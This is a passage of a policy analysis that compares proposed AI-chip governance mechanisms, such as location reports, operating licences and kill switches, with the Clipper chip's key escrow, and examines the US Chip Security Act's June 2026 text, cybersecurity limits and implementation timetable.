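NVIDIA's main historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993. It was meant to give users strong encryption while letting law enforcement read their messages. It used key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a decryption key and releases it to investigators under agreed conditions. The government abandoned the programme after fierce opposition from security experts and privacy advocates.

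Escrow is risky because anyone with the right key can decrypt the messages. A thief or a bribed official with access to the escrowed keys could read them just as the police could. The store of keys also becomes more valuable as more people use the system.

NVIDIA also writes that researchers found flaws in Clipper that malicious parties could exploit to tamper with it, but does not specify who could have done so. This matters for the comparison because a flaw that let users hide from the police would allow evasion, while one that exposed users to criminals would allow third-party abuse.

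The comparison with Clipper fits some governance functions much better than others:

| | Clipper chip | Location reports | Operating licences | Workload inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an outsider access to private content? | Yes, by design | No | No | Possibly, depending on the design |
| Main central target | Escrowed decryption keys | Location records and attestation certificates | Licence-signing keys and the list of approved chips | Update-signing keys; any copies held by auditors |
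| Effect of stealing it | The thief can read messages | The thief can find chips or make false reports | The thief can unlock smuggled chips | The thief may be able to copy weights |
| Effect of destroying it | Police lose access; users can keep communicating | Checks fail; chips keep running | Chips stop when their allowances run out | Depends on whether chips need approval to keep running |

Location reports have little in common with Clipper. The chip's key stays in the chip, and the reports don't require anyone to hold a key to the owner's data. The remaining similarity is that many owners would depend on one organisation to protect sensitive records.

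Licensing, like Clipper, gives attackers a central target, but it mainly puts at risk the owner's ability to use the chips rather than the secrecy that Clipper endangered.

Workload inspection most resembles the Clipper chip when auditors keep copies of a developer's data or the means to decrypt it. An archive of memory snapshots at a regulator's office would be a form of escrow for model weights. A guarantee processor that sends out only a verdict avoids this.

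The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives three reasons why location checks differ from the Clipper chip: they need no new hardware, they cannot access data, and they leave companies in control of an open process. The lack of access to data is the most persuasive reason. The lack of new hardware matters less for security, because the attackers who hit Viasat caused their damage with ordinary management commands. Software is easier to repair than hardware, but it is also easier for an attacker to change. Whether companies stay in control of an open process depends on the rules that the Commerce Department eventually writes.

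### What outsiders can already do

Even without governance functions, AI chips are open to several kinds of outside control:

- **Firmware and drivers.** The chipmaker supplies the firmware and the driver, the program that lets the operating system use the GPU. A malicious version of either could stop the chip.
- **Server management.** An administrator can switch a server off remotely, and so can an intruder who takes over the management controller.
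- **Cloud systems.** A cloud company can shut down a customer's rented machines, as can someone who steals an administrator's login.
- **Monitoring software.** Programs such as NVIDIA's agent already send data about GPUs to outside servers.

A fair comparison should therefore count only what governance adds. The table divides these additions into three kinds. New authority gives someone the power to stop or restrict chips. New secrets are keys or records that somebody has to protect. New dependence means that chips can stop because an outside service fails.

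| Mechanism | New authority | New secrets | New dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reports | None over the chip, though a failed check may start an investigation | Landmark keys and location records | None for running the chip |
| Region locking | Landmark operators can stop chips | Same as location reports | Chips need timely answers from landmarks |
| Operating licences | The authoriser can stop chips by refusing renewal | Licence keys and the list of approved chips | Chips need renewals |
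| Kill commands | The sender can stop connected chips | The key that signs commands | None |
| Metering with existing counters | None, unless the design enforces a quota | Records of use | None, unless a quota needs renewal |
| Guarantee processor | Whoever approves its rules can block jobs | Update keys and encryption keys; possible access to weights | Some designs need regular updates or new rules |
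| Attested workload reports | None over the chip | Logs and, in some designs, snapshots | None for running the chip |

Location reports add the least risk because they leave the owner in control of the machine. They may even improve security if owners install them with integrity checks that detect altered firmware. Licences add some risk in all three columns.

Owners can also refuse existing forms of control more easily than they could refuse a licence. They can often delay a firmware update, disconnect the management network from the internet or move to another cloud company. An effective licence has to work even when the owner is unwilling, so it can't let the owner opt out in similar ways.

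The number of owners affected matters as much as the average risk. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that each of 100 companies has a 1% chance a year of losing its chips to an attack on its own management tools or cloud accounts. Suppose also that a malicious firmware update has a 0.05% chance a year of stopping the chips of all 100. On average, about 1.05 companies lose their chips each year, and the update accounts for only 0.05 of that, although it could stop every company's chips at once.

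Adding an authoriser with a 0.2% chance each year of failing for long enough to stop every licensed chip raises the average to 1.25 companies a year, an increase of 19%. But the chance of all 100 companies losing their chips in the same attack or outage rises fivefold, from 0.05% to 0.25% a year. One company might accept the extra risk to itself, but a government would have to plan for losing all the chips at once.

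The result would be different if the authoriser were much safer than the companies' existing systems, or if chips could run for a month without it. The calculation also leaves out any public benefit from stopping dangerous or illegal computing. A government could reasonably accept more risk to chip owners if licensing prevented a greater harm, but it should then count shutdowns of honest owners' chips among the harms of licensing.

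### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The Chip Security Act has had support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), by a vote of 42 to 0 (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). Huizenga then offered the Act's June text as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill.

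The defence bill itself was more contentious. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026, *US House passes defense authorization bill*). China also objected that month to efforts to add the Act and two other chip measures to the bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

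In September, NVIDIA and AMD sought changes to the Act, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

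House and Senate leaders have since agreed to attach the Act to the final defence bill, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law if it stays in the bill. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had neither released the final text nor voted on it.

### Does the Act ban kill switches?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. Huizenga's June text is weaker. It provides that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here would include region locking.

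This means Congress would not be ordering the department to require kill switches. Chipmakers could still build them, and the clause does not plainly bar the department from ever requiring them. If the department tried to, a chipmaker could cite the clause in court. The outcome would be uncertain, because another clause preserves the department's existing powers under export law.

The cybersecurity protection has also become narrower. The clause in Huizenga's August 2025 draft covered mechanisms that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The June version covers only those that would "meaningfully undermine" it, so the department could argue that a small added risk was acceptable. Allowing some risk may be unavoidable, since any new software adds some, but the text does not define "meaningfully".

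Other limits in the June text are more useful. The first set of required mechanisms must use techniques feasible on the day the Act becomes law. That would make it hard to justify requiring an operating licence, which Ansari rates as still needing research and development. The Act also does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to chips, and its requirements do not apply to chips in the United States.

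*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes the opposite criticism, that the version the House committee passed in March is too slow and too lenient. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the paper's main points still hold for the June text. The table compares claims by Rehman and the Act's supporters with the June text.

| Claim | Source | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| The Act forbids kill switches | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Too strong; the Act does not direct the department to require them |
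| Location data stay with companies unless there is a problem | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Not guaranteed; the department may record every exported chip's location and user |
| Sites without network connections can comply | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Possible through audits or company attestations, but the department decides what to require |
| On-site inspections are only one option | Rehman | Correct |
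| Stronger mechanisms could take four years | Rehman | Correct; the assessment may take two years and the new requirement two more |

The option of an inspection matters for a site with no internet connection, because connecting it only to answer location queries would expose it to remote attacks. But an impostor or a bribed inspector could get close enough to tamper with a server. Rehman wants random or short-notice visits so that smugglers can't prepare. The owner would still need time to confirm an inspector's identity with the authority, and should have staff accompany the inspector.

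The Act's timetable creates a further problem for security. The dates below assume that the President signs it on 31 December 2026.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2027 | The department recommends mechanisms to Congress |
| 27 September 2027 | It proposes regulations |
| 31 December 2027 | It issues the final rule, and exported chips must have a mechanism |
| 31 December 2028 | It reports on stronger mechanisms, including any new vulnerabilities they might introduce |
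| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for requiring stronger mechanisms, if the assessment took the full two years |

The department would have to consult cybersecurity experts before choosing the first mechanisms. But the June text explicitly requires an analysis of new vulnerabilities only for the stronger mechanisms, and that analysis could arrive a year after the first ones became compulsory. The instruction to prioritise reducing cybersecurity and confidentiality risks also applies only to the stronger mechanisms.

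The department could include the same analysis in its first report without waiting for Congress to change the law. Rehman would prefer the department to finish well before the deadlines. The May 2025 version set shorter ones, allowing 180 days instead of a year for the first mechanisms. Faster action would help catch smugglers sooner but leave less time to find flaws. Starting with inspections, and adding software checks as they passed independent tests, would reduce this conflict.
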